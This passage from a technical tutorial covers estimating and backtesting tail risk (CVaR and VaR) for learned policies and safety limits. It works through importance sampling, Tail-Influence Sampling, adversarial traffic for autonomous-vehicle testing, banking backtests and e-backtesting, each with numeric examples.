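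### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws episodes from a distribution q in which failures are more common than under the normal distribution p. Each episode then gets the weight w = p/q, its probability in normal operation divided by its probability in the sample. Weighted averages are correct on average as long as q can produce every costly episode that p can. For CVaR, the weights go into the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression, which the tester minimises over η as before:

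η + (1/(αN)) × Σ wᵢ × max(Cᵢ − η, 0)

Suppose a delivery robot meets a wet floor in 1% of episodes, fails in 10% of those, and never fails otherwise. It then fails in 0.1% of all episodes. A thousand randomly sampled episodes would contain one failure on average, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate would be about as large as the rate itself.

Now the tester makes the floor wet in half of the episodes. A wet episode has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a dry one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A thousand episodes contain about 50 failures, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%. The standard error is 14% of that value. It would take about 53,000 ordinary episodes to get the same precision. CVaR at α = 1% is 10, and its estimate has the same relative precision because all the cost falls in the tail.

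The method can also make the estimate worse. Suppose the robot also fails in 0.1% of dry episodes, for a reason the tester hasn't thought of, so the true failure rate is about 0.2%. The table shows results for 1,000 episodes. Standard errors are in percentage points, and the computed standard error is what the tester would typically get from a sample with no dry-floor failures.

| Share of episodes with a wet floor | Chance of no dry-floor failure | Typical estimate in that case | Computed standard error | True standard error |
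|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ordinary sampling) | 37% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 61% | 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.010 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the estimate is half the true rate and looks ten times as precise as the one from ordinary sampling. Averaged over many batches, the estimate is still correct, because in the remaining 1% of batches a dry-floor failure with a weight of 99 raises it to about 10%. A tester who runs only one batch will almost certainly not see such a failure.

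Testers commonly judge whether an estimate has converged by computing its variance from the weighted sample. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that this check is unreliable. For any tolerance, the estimate will probably pass by a sample size that depends only on that tolerance, however far apart p and q are. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that general-purpose rare-event methods can seriously underestimate failure rates in this way when nobody can analyse the system's internal logic.

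They instead estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. A neural network learns a region meant to contain all the failures, and importance sampling measures the probability of that region. If the network is poor, the region is too large, and the bound is too high but still valid. The guarantee that no failure lies outside the region requires failures to be monotone, meaning that making the inputs more extreme never turns a failure into a success. A learned policy that succeeds in heavy rain but fails in drizzle would violate that condition.

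Importance sampling can also be combined with extrapolation. *Optimizing tail risks using an importance sampling based extrapolation for heavy-tailed objectives* (2020) approximates CVaR at a very small α from samples at a larger α, using the fact that heavy tails look similar at different scales. The method requires the probability density of the random inputs, which a simulator's designer may know but an operator in the field usually does not.

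### Tail-Influence Sampling

Bourigault and colleagues' method, Tail-Influence Sampling (TIS), queries individual steps. A step is a state paired with an action, such as a robot moving left from a given square or a language model answering a given prompt. The evaluator queries each step separately to estimate the probabilities of its outcomes. It then works back from the end of the episode, combining these estimates into a distribution of the total return. If a step can occur at several points in an episode, each query of it improves the estimate at all of those points. Bourigault and colleagues measure returns, so their tail contains the lowest totals.

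TIS decides how many queries each step should get.

1. A pilot queries every step equally often and fits a provisional model. In the main experiments, this took roughly a tenth to a quarter of the budget.
2. For each pilot outcome, the method calculates how far one such observation would move the estimated CVaR, adding up the effects at every point where the step occurs. The standard deviation of these effects is the step's influence score, σ.
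3. The remaining queries go to the steps in proportion to their scores, apart from a small share that the method spreads evenly.
4. The final CVaR estimate uses only the new queries.

The allocation rule follows from the error formula. If step g gets n_g queries, the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate is approximately the sum of σ_g²/n_g. For a fixed total number of queries, this error is smallest when n_g is proportional to σ_g. For two steps with scores σ_g of 1 and 3 and a budget of 100 queries, an even split gives an error of 1/50 + 9/50 = 0.20, while a split of 25 and 75 gives 0.16.

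A step's score can differ greatly from how often the step occurs or how much its outcomes vary. Bourigault and colleagues describe two steps, A and B, that occur equally often and have rewards with the same mean and variance, but only A can lead to a total in the tail. If TIS spreads a fifth of the queries evenly, it gives the rest to A, so A gets 90% of the queries and B gets 10%.

The pilot is the weak point because it can miss rare outcomes. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 67% chance of not appearing in 40 pilot queries. If that outcome is what makes the step dangerous, the step may score zero and get only its part of the evenly spread share. Because the error formula divides by n_g, one undersampled step can dominate the total error. In a test where an even split was already the best choice, TIS had 4.3 to 5.4 times the squared error of that split.

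To guard against this, anchored TIS averages the influence-based shares with shares proportional to each step's expected frequency under the pilot model. Each step gets at least half the share that either rule alone would give it, so the main part of the squared error is at most twice that of the better rule. The anchor doesn't help with a step that gets too small a share under both rules, such as one that is rarely reached and looked harmless in the pilot.

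The table compares both versions against running complete episodes, using α = 10% and the same total number of steps. Values below 1 favor TIS.

| Task | Squared error relative to complete episodes, plain TIS | Anchored TIS |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking: an agent crosses a slippery grid beside a cliff | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Inventory: a policy restocks goods under random demand and disruptions | 0.30 | 0.35 |
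| Language models reviewing answers to exam questions, six calls | 1.4 to 26 | 0.65 to 1.02 |

Part of the large gains on the first two tasks comes from allocating samples by tail influence. On CliffWalking, TIS had 41% less squared error than an allocation by expected visits and 18% less than one designed for estimating the mean. It also beat complete episodes and allocation by visits in all 18 versions of the inventory task.

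In the exam task, each prompt contained a question from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the current answer and a confidence level, and the model could revise the answer and the confidence level. Plain TIS did worse than complete episodes for all six models, and worse than an even split for two of them. With the anchor, TIS did better than complete episodes, but only modestly.

Results on financial questions depended on the model. With six calls and 200 queries per prompt, anchored TIS had 0.30 and 0.47 times the squared error of complete episodes for Phi-4-mini under two review procedures, but about twice the error for Qwen3-4B. Qwen's answers hardly varied, so its errors seldom appeared in the pilots. This was the rare-failure case described earlier, where CVaR is only a rescaled mean, so a tail-specific score adds no information. Bourigault and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the pilot's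 tail scores with its scores for the mean, and using a mean-based allocation if they are close. This rule picked the better design, or one about as good, in 141 of 148 cases.

These experiments are easier than many real evaluations. The prompts left out the conversation history, so each exam question had only 91 distinct prompts, and the same ones kept recurring. An agent whose prompt includes everything it has done so far would rarely get the same prompt twice. The α of 10% also makes the experiments easier, because at 0.1% the outcomes that matter could be far too rare for a pilot of this size.

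### Driverless cars in adversarial traffic

The largest demonstrations of importance sampling are in tests of autonomous vehicles. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations for the car under test. Normally, each surrounding vehicle chooses its maneuvers with probabilities estimated from real driving. When a crash is possible within about a second, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous maneuver, while the other vehicles keep their normal probabilities.

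Each step has a ratio, which is the maneuver's natural probability divided by the probability actually used, and an episode's weight is the product of these ratios. Most of the ratios are 1 because the network doesn't intervene at those steps. Training penalises crashes with large weights because they make the estimate noisy. It skips the uncritical steps, which were more than 99% of the total.

The table shows how many tests would estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

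| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

Feng and colleagues checked the estimate for the two-lane highway against 234 million episodes in natural traffic. The crash rates agreed, as did the mix of crash types and severities. This is good evidence that the weights were right. But at the measured rate, 234 million episodes contain only about 37 crashes, so the check could have missed a difference of about a quarter in the overall rate and larger differences in the rates of individual crash types.

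The track results, in which a real car reacted to virtual traffic, have weaker support. Nobody drove 25 million test runs, so the baseline must have been calculated from the estimated crash rate. If the trained traffic missed half the crashes, the estimated rate would be too low and the calculated speed-up would be larger.

Feng and colleagues saw an underestimate of this kind during development. When the network learned from traffic it was controlling, it caused more and more crashes, which looked like progress, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. They solved the problem by generating the training episodes with a fixed rule.

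Later work from the same group added human error to the simulated traffic (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). Simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, at rates tuned until the crashes match real statistics. *Part II* (2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in the simulator and 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match shows that the tuning worked for human drivers, but it doesn't independently test how people would behave around a driverless car.

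They then tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, over about 3,500 simulated laps and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a small roundabout when another vehicle entered at a particular position, and the developers fixed it. But at that rate, the car would crash about every 330 miles in natural traffic. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method works for a car as safe as a human driver, which would crash about once in 330,000 miles.

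The method also chooses which vehicle to make dangerous by using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. If the car fails in a situation that a human would handle easily, the method may not make that situation more frequent. Like the robot's dry-floor failure, the crash would then occur only at its natural rate, and it would probably not occur in a few thousand laps.

### Reusing episodes from older policies

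Reusing old episodes requires no new data collection, and importance sampling can in principle correct them for a change of policy. It weights each episode by the product, over all its steps, of the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. Unlike EVO's adjustment, it leaves the recorded costs unchanged.

Small differences between the policies are a problem because they multiply over an episode. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Each step multiplies the episode's weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and the square of this factor averages 1.04. Over T steps, the average squared weight is 1.04^T. The effective sample size is usually approximated as the number of episodes divided by this figure.

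| Steps per episode | Average squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 old episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 6,800 |
| 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 200 | 2,550 | 4 |

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that the same quantity governs how many samples are necessary and how many are sufficient. Estimating a tail takes even more samples, because at α = 1%, an effective sample size of 200 episodes includes only about two from the tail.

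The weights can also have heavy tails in the strict sense. If each step in the example has a fixed chance of ending the episode, the weights have infinite variance once episodes average 26 steps or more, because long episodes become rarer more slowly than their squared weights grow. With continuous actions, the weights can have infinite variance after a single step. This happens if both policies draw actions from normal distributions and the new policy's variance is at least twice the old one's. The estimate then has the same problem as an average of costs with ξ of 1/2 or more, even if the costs are bounded.

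Capping the weights makes the variance finite, but it lowers the estimated risk whenever the cap affects a costly episode. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests reducing the difference between the two distributions when there are too few samples. Here, that means reusing only episodes from policies very close to the current one. Cost critics avoid the long products by using data on single steps. But if the old policy never tried an action, neither approach can estimate what that action costs.

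### Failures the samples leave out

All these methods estimate risk under the distribution p that the tester supplies. Feng and colleagues list six layers of a driving scenario, but their traffic model covers only road geometry and moving objects, leaving out layers such as weather and temporary changes like roadworks. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding objects, so their driving simulation could not produce a crash caused by failing to see a pedestrian. They name the gap between simulation and reality as one of the main challenges. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing crash simulations for biases in how road users behave, how vehicles move and how often each situation arises.

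If the simulator lacks a condition that occurs in real operation, its estimate excludes the failures that condition causes, however many episodes are simulated. Evidence about those failures has to come from real operation, where no weighting can reduce the number of episodes needed. By the rule of three, it takes about 6,000 independent real episodes without such a failure to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.05%.

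## Tests that compare a tail forecast with outcomes

A backtest compares forecasts with the outcomes that followed. It starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the forecast is correct, and rejects it if the outcomes would be too unlikely under that hypothesis. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a forecast that is wrong by a stated amount. A forecast that passes a test with little power may still be wrong, because such a test often fails to reject wrong forecasts. Most of these tests come from banking, where the forecast is of a day's trading loss rather than an episode's cost.

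### Counting exceedances

If a VaR forecast is correct and costs have no ties, each episode exceeds it with probability α. Kupiec's test compares the observed share of exceedances, x out of N independent episodes, with α:

LR = 2 × [ x ln((x/N)/α) + (N − x) ln((1 − x/N)/(1 − α)) ]

If the forecast is correct and N is large, this likelihood ratio follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

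Suppose α = 1% and 1,000 episodes contain 16 exceedances instead of the expected 10. The first term is 16 × ln(1.6) = 7.52 and the second is 984 × ln(0.984/0.99) = −5.98, so LR is 2 × 1.54 = 3.08. The test does not reject the forecast, although there were 60% more exceedances than expected. It would reject the forecast at 17 exceedances, where LR is 4.09, but not at any count from 5 to 16. If the true exceedance rate is 1.5%, the test rejects the forecast only about a third of the time, and if it is 2%, about 78% of the time.

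The chi-squared approximation is poor when few exceedances are expected. At α = 1%, 250 episodes with no exceedance give an LR of 5.03, which is large enough to reject the forecast, but a correct forecast produces this result 8% of the time. Using exact binomial probabilities avoids the problem.

The test needs another adjustment when costs are whole numbers. In the earlier distribution with costs of 0, 10, 50 and 200, VaR at α = 5% is 10, but only 4% of episodes cost more than 10. With enough data, a test against 5% would reject this correct forecast. Replacing α with the forecast probability of exceeding VaR, here 4%, corrects the test.

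An exceedance count also does not measure how wrong the VaR forecast is. If 3% of episodes exceed a 1% VaR forecast of 10, the true VaR could be 10.1 or 10,000. Acerbi and Szekely (2017), in *General properties of backtestable statistics*, prove that even the exact exceedance rate shows only whether the true VaR lies above or below the forecast.

### Checking for clusters

A forecast can have the right total number of exceedances even if they all fall in one bad week. Christoffersen's 1998 test compares the exceedance rate immediately after an exceedance with the rate after any other episode. If 5 of the 16 exceedances in the example came directly before another, the rate would be 5/16 (31%) after an exceedance and 11/983 (1.1%) after other episodes. The likelihood ratio statistic for the difference would be about 23, far above the cut-off of 3.84. Adding Kupiec's statistic gives a joint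 test of frequency and clustering, with a cut-off of 5.99.

The test is useful only if the order of the episodes is meaningful, as in a deployment log. In simulated episodes with independently drawn starting states, a cluster would suggest a fault in the simulator. The test also misses clusters of exceedances that are close together but not adjacent. Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, report that practitioners mostly prefer to look at a plot of the exceedances.

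### Why severity is harder to test than frequency

Kupiec's test works for any cost distribution without ties, because under a correct forecast each episode has the same known probability of exceeding the threshold. The distribution of exceedance sizes, however, depends on the cost distribution. Suppose the forecast CVaR is 20 and ten exceedances average 26. That average is nearly four standard errors too high if tail costs have a standard deviation of 5, but less than one if the standard deviation is 20. The tester therefore needs either a forecast of the whole tail or an estimate of its spread from the same ten exceedances.

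CVaR is also the average of outcomes beyond the VaR, a threshold that nobody observes. To test a CVaR forecast, the tester has to decide which episodes belong to the tail, and an error in the VaR forecast can put the wrong episodes there.

### Scoring VaR and CVaR together

In 2011, Gneiting proved that CVaR alone is not elicitable, which led many people in banking to conclude that it could not be backtested. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule, a function of the forecast and the outcome, has its lowest expected value only when the forecast is the true value. Squared error is such a rule for the mean, and the lopsided penalty of quantile regression is one for VaR.

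A small example shows why no scoring rule can always give the true CVaR the lowest expected score. Let α = 10%. In environment A, every episode costs 10. In environment B, 5% of episodes cost 20 and the rest cost nothing. CVaR is 10 in both. If such a rule existed, a forecast of 10 would have the lowest expected score in A and in B, and therefore also in an even mixture of the two. But in the mixture, 2.5% of episodes cost 20 and 50% cost 10, so CVaR is (2.5% × 20 + 7.5% × 10) / 10% = 12.5, and the rule would favor a wrong forecast.

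Fissler and Ziegel later proved that a scoring rule exists for VaR and CVaR as a pair. For a VaR forecast V and a positive CVaR forecast K, one such rule is

score = [ V + max(C − V, 0)/α ] / K + ln K

*Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (Dimitriadis and Bayer, 2019) uses this rule, apart from a constant and the sign convention. The expected value of the bracket is the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression, whose minimum over V is the true CVaR. At that minimum, the expected score is CVaR/K + ln K, which is lowest when K is the true CVaR. In the four-cost distribution, where VaR is 10 and CVaR is 72, forecasting both correctly gives an expected score of 5.28. Halving the CVaR forecast raises the score to 5.58, and doubling the forecast raises the score to 5.47.

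Scores like these can rank forecasts but can't show that the best one is good enough, because the lowest achievable score depends on the unknown cost distribution. Acerbi and Szekely argued in 2014 that elicitability therefore matters for choosing between models, not for testing one. They noted that banks backtest VaR by counting how often losses exceed it, even though VaR has a scoring rule, and that people routinely test variance forecasts even though variance, like expected shortfall, is not elicitable on its own. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting agree in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) that testing a forecast does not require elicitability.

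They do argue, though, that tests of correctness can fail to distinguish a more informed forecaster from a less informed one. In their simulation, each outcome comes from a normal distribution with its own mean. One forecaster knows the mean each time, and the other knows only the overall distribution. Both are correct given the information they have, so a conventional test gives no grounds to reject either. In 10,000 runs of 250 outcomes each, a comparison of joint scores found the informed forecaster significantly better 87% of the time and never significantly worse. A cost critic that distinguishes dangerous starting states from safe ones would differ in the same way from a critic that gives every state the same CVaR.

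Acerbi and Szekely partly revised their position in 2017. They now call a quantity backtestable only if its forecast can be tested against outcomes without using any other forecast, which excludes CVaR. Their tests remain valid, but a test that also uses a VaR forecast can't show whether the CVaR forecast or the VaR forecast was wrong.

### The main tests of CVaR

All the tests in this table use the observed costs, but they require different forecasts and can miss different errors.

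| Test | Null hypothesis | Forecasts required | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z1: average cost of exceedances | VaR and the tail beyond it are correct | VaR, CVaR and the tail | Too many exceedances |
| Z2: total cost of exceedances | VaR and the tail beyond it are correct | VaR and CVaR, plus the tail for an exact p-value | Exceedances that are too severe but too few |
| Z3: ranks of all outcomes | The whole distribution is correct | The whole distribution | Errors that cancel between episodes |
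| Average tail score | Tail probabilities are correct | The tail | The size of the most extreme costs |
| Regression | CVaR is correct at every forecast level | CVaR, and VaR in one version | Differences in risk between episodes with the same forecast |

Z1, Z2 and Z3 come from Acerbi and Szekely's 2014 paper. For costs and a constant forecast, the first two are

Z1 = 1 − (average cost of the exceedances) / K

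Z2 = 1 − (total cost of the exceedances) / (αN × K)

Both statistics have an expected value of zero if the forecasts are correct, and negative values suggest that the forecast is too low. To get the p-value, the tester simulates many batches of outcomes from the forecast tail and finds the fraction whose statistic is lower than the observed one.

Z2 often doesn't need the simulation. With 250 outcomes and α = 2.5%, its 5% cut-off was close to −0.7 for most of the tails that Acerbi and Szekely tried, and −0.82 for the heaviest. The test is therefore weak at that sample size, since it rejects a forecast only when the total cost of the exceedances is at least about 70% higher than forecast. The cut-off moves closer to zero as the expected number of exceedances, six in this case, increases.

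Z3 replaces each outcome with its rank in the forecast distribution, then uses those ranks to re-estimate CVaR under each forecast.

The next table gives the power of the three tests in Acerbi and Szekely's simulations, which used 250 outcomes, a nearly normal forecast distribution and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Z1 applies only where the VaR forecast is correct.

| True losses compared with the forecast | True CVaR above forecast by | Z1 | Z2 | Z3 | VaR exceedance count |
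|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14% larger | 14% | – | 47% | 39% | 39% |
| All 34% larger | 34% | – | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| Heavier tail, same variance | 23% | – | 12% | 49% | 12% |
| Heavier tail, same VaR | 62% | 92% | 39% | 80% | 34% |

Z2 does best when all losses are larger than forecast. In a nearly normal tail, making every loss 14% larger raises the exceedance rate from 2.5% to about 4%, so even a plain count of exceedances detects much of the error. Z1 and Z3 do better when the forecast tail has the wrong shape. The comparison with the exceedance count somewhat favors the CVaR tests, because the count uses α = 1% and the CVaR tests use α = 2.5%.

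### How a VaR error can hide or imitate a CVaR error

In the third row of the power table, Z2 has little power because the true VaR is lower than the forecast. Exceedances are more severe than expected but occur in about 2.1% of cases instead of 2.5%, so the two errors partly cancel.

A larger example shows this in both directions. Suppose the CVaR forecast is 20 at α = 1% and the tester runs 10,000 episodes. The plain CVaR estimate is then the average of the 100 highest costs.

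| VaR forecast | Exceedances | Their average cost | Average of the 100 highest costs | Z1 | Z2 | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 15 | 100 | 26 | 26 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 26 |
| 15 | 130 | 20 | 21.3 | 0 | −0.30 | 21.5 |
| 15 | 80 | 25 | 22.9 | −0.25 | 0 | 23 |
| 12 | 150 | 17.8 | 20 | +0.11 | −0.34 | 20.8 |

With 80 exceedances, the VaR forecast is too high, which cancels the effect of the CVaR error on Z2. Z2 is therefore exactly zero, although the plain estimate is 22.9. In the last row, the CVaR forecast matches the data, but the VaR forecast is too low. Fifty milder episodes then count as exceedances, and Z2 falls to −0.34, more than three standard errors below zero. These episodes also lower the average used in Z1, which makes the CVaR forecast look too high.

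Z1 can miss an error completely if the VaR and CVaR forecasts are both for the same wrong α. For exponential costs with mean 1, the correct figures at α = 1% are a VaR of 4.61 and a CVaR of 5.61. Submitting the 5% figures instead, 3.00 and 4.00, understates CVaR by 29%. But costs above 3.00 average exactly 4.00, so Z1 has an expected value of zero, just as it would for correct forecasts. Kupiec's test would easily detect the error, because five times as many episodes as expected exceed the forecast VaR.

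The adjusted estimate in the last column is the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression evaluated at the forecast VaR. The expected value of this expression is lowest at the true VaR, where it equals the true CVaR, so a VaR error can only raise it. Acerbi and Szekely's 2017 paper uses this property in a "ridge backtest", which compares the CVaR forecast with the adjusted estimate. A VaR error can then cause a false alarm but can't hide a CVaR forecast that is too low, and for a safety limit a false alarm is the less harmful mistake. In the last two rows the standard error is about 1, so a test would probably reject the forecast of 20 when the estimate is 23, but not when it is 20.8.

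### Tests on the forecast probabilities of outcomes

Another group of tests uses only u, the forecast probability of a cost at least as high as the observed one. If the forecast is correct, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A test that Du and Escanciano published in 2017 gives each episode a score of (α − u)/α if u is below α, and zero otherwise. An episode just beyond VaR scores almost 0, and an extremely unlikely one scores almost 1. If the forecast is correct, the average score is α/2. *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025) uses this as the null hypothesis when testing market-risk models.

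Unlike Z1 and Z2, this test needs no simulation, because the score has the same distribution under a correct forecast for every continuous tail. However, the score can't exceed 1. If the forecast VaR is 15 at α = 1% and the tail is exponential with a mean excess of 5, the forecast probability of a cost of at least 38 is about 0.01%. A cost of 38 therefore scores 0.99, while a cost of 1,000 scores 1.00. In a batch of 10,000 episodes, replacing one cost of 38 with a cost of 1,000 raises the plain CVaR estimate by 9.6 but barely changes the test result. This is a serious weakness if the limit is meant to prevent rare catastrophes.

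### Regression tests

Dimitriadis and Bayer test whether CVaR rises and falls one for one with its forecast. They fit the line

CVaR of the outcome = a + b × (CVaR forecast)

and test whether a = 0 and b = 1. Since CVaR has no scoring rule of its own, they fit a second line for VaR at the same time, using the joint score. The auxiliary version of the test uses VaR forecasts for that second line. The strict version uses the CVaR forecasts for both, so it needs no VaR forecast. A third version fixes b at 1 and tests only the intercept, which allows a one-sided test for forecasts that are too low. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) also does without VaR forecasts, using e-processes, running scores that a tester can check at any time.

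Fitting a regression line requires forecasts that vary. If a frozen policy has a single CVaR forecast for all episodes, only the intercept version works, and its intercept is the CVaR estimated directly from the outcomes minus the forecast. The full regression suits a cost critic that predicts a different CVaR for each starting state.

The intercept version can fail with such a critic because it pools the forecast errors from all states. Suppose half the starting states always have zero cost and the other half have exponential costs with mean 1. At α = 1%, the correct CVaR forecasts are 0 and 5.61. But the CVaR of the pooled errors is 0.18 instead of 0, so with enough episodes the test would reject a perfect forecast. Dimitriadis and Bayer found this distortion negligible for realistic financial data, where the tail mostly keeps its shape and only its scale changes, but cost tails can differ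 much more between starting states in a robot task.

Dimitriadis and Bayer compared their tests with two earlier types of test in simulations at α = 2.5%. McNeil and Frey's test checks the average gap between exceedances and the CVaR forecast, so it has the same weakness as Z1. With 2,500 outcomes, the strict test had more power than McNeil and Frey's against four of five kinds of forecast error, including forecasts for the wrong α. McNeil and Frey's test did well only against forecasts with the wrong tail shape. A test by Nolde and Ziegel that uses only VaR and CVaR forecasts had power similar to the strict test in these cases, but it rejected correct forecasts too often in small samples. In one setting with 250 outcomes and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, Nolde and Ziegel's test rejected 29% of correct forecasts, compared with 9% for the strict test and 14% for the intercept test. Dimitriadis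 and Bayer did not include Acerbi and Szekely's statistics, so the two sets of simulations can't be used to rank all the tests together.

The intercept test, applied to 2,432 days of returns for 200 large US stocks, rejected CVaR forecasts with normal tails for at least 94% of the stocks. It rejected only 7% to 14% of forecasts with Student-t tails when the models used at least 1,000 days of data and were refitted at least quarterly. The cost critic in early WCSAC also relied on the assumption of a normal distribution.

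### Forecasts from large learned models

A forecast from a learned model can be wrong because the model leaves something out or because it was fitted to limited data. Du, Escanciano and Pei (2026) show in *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* that conventional tests can confuse the two. They simulated outcomes for which a linear model with 25 to 150 predictors had the right form, then estimated its coefficients with lasso, a method that shrinks many of them towards zero. The conventional test multiplies each forecast error by a chosen function of the predictors and checks whether the average product is zero. It was set to reject a correct model 5% of the time, but the actual rate was 11.5% to 39.5%. Even with 5,000 observations, the rate for 150 predictors was 33.5%.

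Their correction removes the part of the chosen function that the CVaR model's predictors can reproduce. This makes the test insensitive to small errors in the coefficients, and the rejection rate falls to between 3% and 8.5%. In an application to economic growth in Canada, the correction removed one rejection, raising the p-value from 0.0002 to 0.81, and created another, lowering the p-value from 0.78 to 0.006.

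The correction helps a tester decide whether a critic needs different inputs or merely more data. A safety constraint, however, depends on the number the critic produces, and a CVaR that is too low because of estimation error is just as dangerous as one that is too low because the model has the wrong form. To check a limit, the tester should therefore test the reported forecast without the correction.

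The corrected test also needs a lot of data to detect real faults. Du and colleagues made tail risk depend on the predictors in a nonlinear way that the model could not represent. With 150 predictors and 5,000 observations, the test detected the strongest form of this nonlinearity only 39.5% of the time. The evaluation set had 1,500 outcomes, about 150 of them in the tail at α = 10%.

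## Running a backtest on a trained policy

A backtest needs forecasts recorded in advance, new episodes and a decision rule. Some evaluations of learned critics come close. Somayaji NS et al. and Groom et al. compared predicted distributions with new runs of a frozen policy, but they reported average errors over the whole distribution rather than testing the tail with a known false-alarm rate. Tetteh and Fleming measured the CVaR of finished policies but compared it with the cost limit rather than with a forecast.

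### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy and the critic, including the way the policy picks its actions.
2. Fix the smallest error worth detecting. If the forecast CVaR is 20 and the limit is 25, the test should be able to detect a true CVaR of 25, which means a forecast at 80% of the truth.
3. Choose the threshold for rejecting the forecast, and compute how many episodes the test needs.
4. Draw new episodes from the deployment population. Episodes from training, or from choosing between versions of the policy, don't count. In the method of McCarthy and colleagues, a separate exploration policy collects the training data, so those episodes also come from the wrong policy.
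5. Record the VaR and CVaR forecasts before each episode. They may depend on the starting state but on nothing that happens later. If the critic predicts discounted cost, the outcome must be the discounted cost too.
6. Run the episodes, update the test and apply the decision rule.

Most of the tests in the previous section could be used for the last step, but the tester must fix the number of episodes in advance. Looking at the results early, or adding episodes after an unclear result, raises these tests' false-alarm rate. The e-backtest avoids this problem.

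### Scoring one episode

Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, developed the method for bank regulators, who want to act as soon as there is evidence that a bank understates its risk. Ruodu Wang has since pointed out that the same idea works outside banking. With a VaR forecast V and a CVaR forecast K, an episode of cost C gets the score

e = max(C − V, 0) / (α × (K − V))

The score divides the episode's overshoot above V by the average overshoot that the two forecasts imply, counting episodes below V as zero. If V is the true VaR, the true average overshoot is α × (CVaR − V) by the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression, so the average score is (CVaR − V)/(K − V). This is at most 1 if K is high enough and above 1 if K is too low. As in the ridge backtest, if K is too low, the average score is above 1 even when V is wrong.

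### Combining the scores

The test keeps a running product M, which starts at 1. After each episode, the tester multiplies it by

1 − λ + λe

where λ is the betting fraction, a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses before seeing the outcome. The name comes from a gambler who stakes a fraction λ of their money on a bet that pays e for every unit staked, and keeps the rest. If the forecasts are adequate, the bet doesn't make money on average, so the gambler is unlikely ever to get rich. Ville's inequality makes this precise: the probability that M ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A tester who rejects the forecast as soon as M reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs and however often they look.

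Suppose α = 10%, V = 10 and K = 20. The denominator is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the score equals the overshoot. With a betting fraction of 0.05, six episodes might go as follows.

| Episode | Cost | Score | Multiplier | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 1.70 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 2.45 | 3.57 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 1.05 | 3.75 |

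The gambler loses 5% in each episode without an exceedance, but the two episodes with exceedances more than make up for these losses. The tester would reject the forecast after the fifth episode if the threshold were 3.5, but would continue if it were 20.

A fixed λ gives a valid test but not necessarily a powerful one. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the λ that would have made M grow fastest on the earlier outcomes. A convenient approximation is

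λ = Σ(e − 1) / Σ(e − 1)²

where the sums run over all earlier episodes and the tester limits the result to between 0 and 1/2. For the seventh episode in the example, this gives 41/1,041, or about 0.04. If the earlier scores average less than 1, λ is 0 and M stays where it is. The upper limit matters because at λ = 1 a single episode without an exceedance would reduce M to zero permanently.

When forecasts vary between episodes, this calculation can either use the scores that earlier episodes actually received or apply the current forecast to all the earlier costs. Wang and colleagues recommend running both versions and averaging the two products, because either can do badly alone.

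### When the VaR forecast is wrong

A wrong VaR forecast can still cause a false alarm when the CVaR forecast is right. For exponential costs with mean 1 at α = 1%, the true VaR is 4.61 and the true CVaR is 5.61. With the correct CVaR forecast, the average score is 1.14 if the VaR forecast is 4 and 1.36 if it is 5.2, so M will eventually grow in both cases.

Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if V is at or above the true VaR and the gap K − V is at least as large as the true gap. A developer who wants a safety margin should therefore add it to both forecasts. Raising V alone narrows the gap and can inflate the scores.

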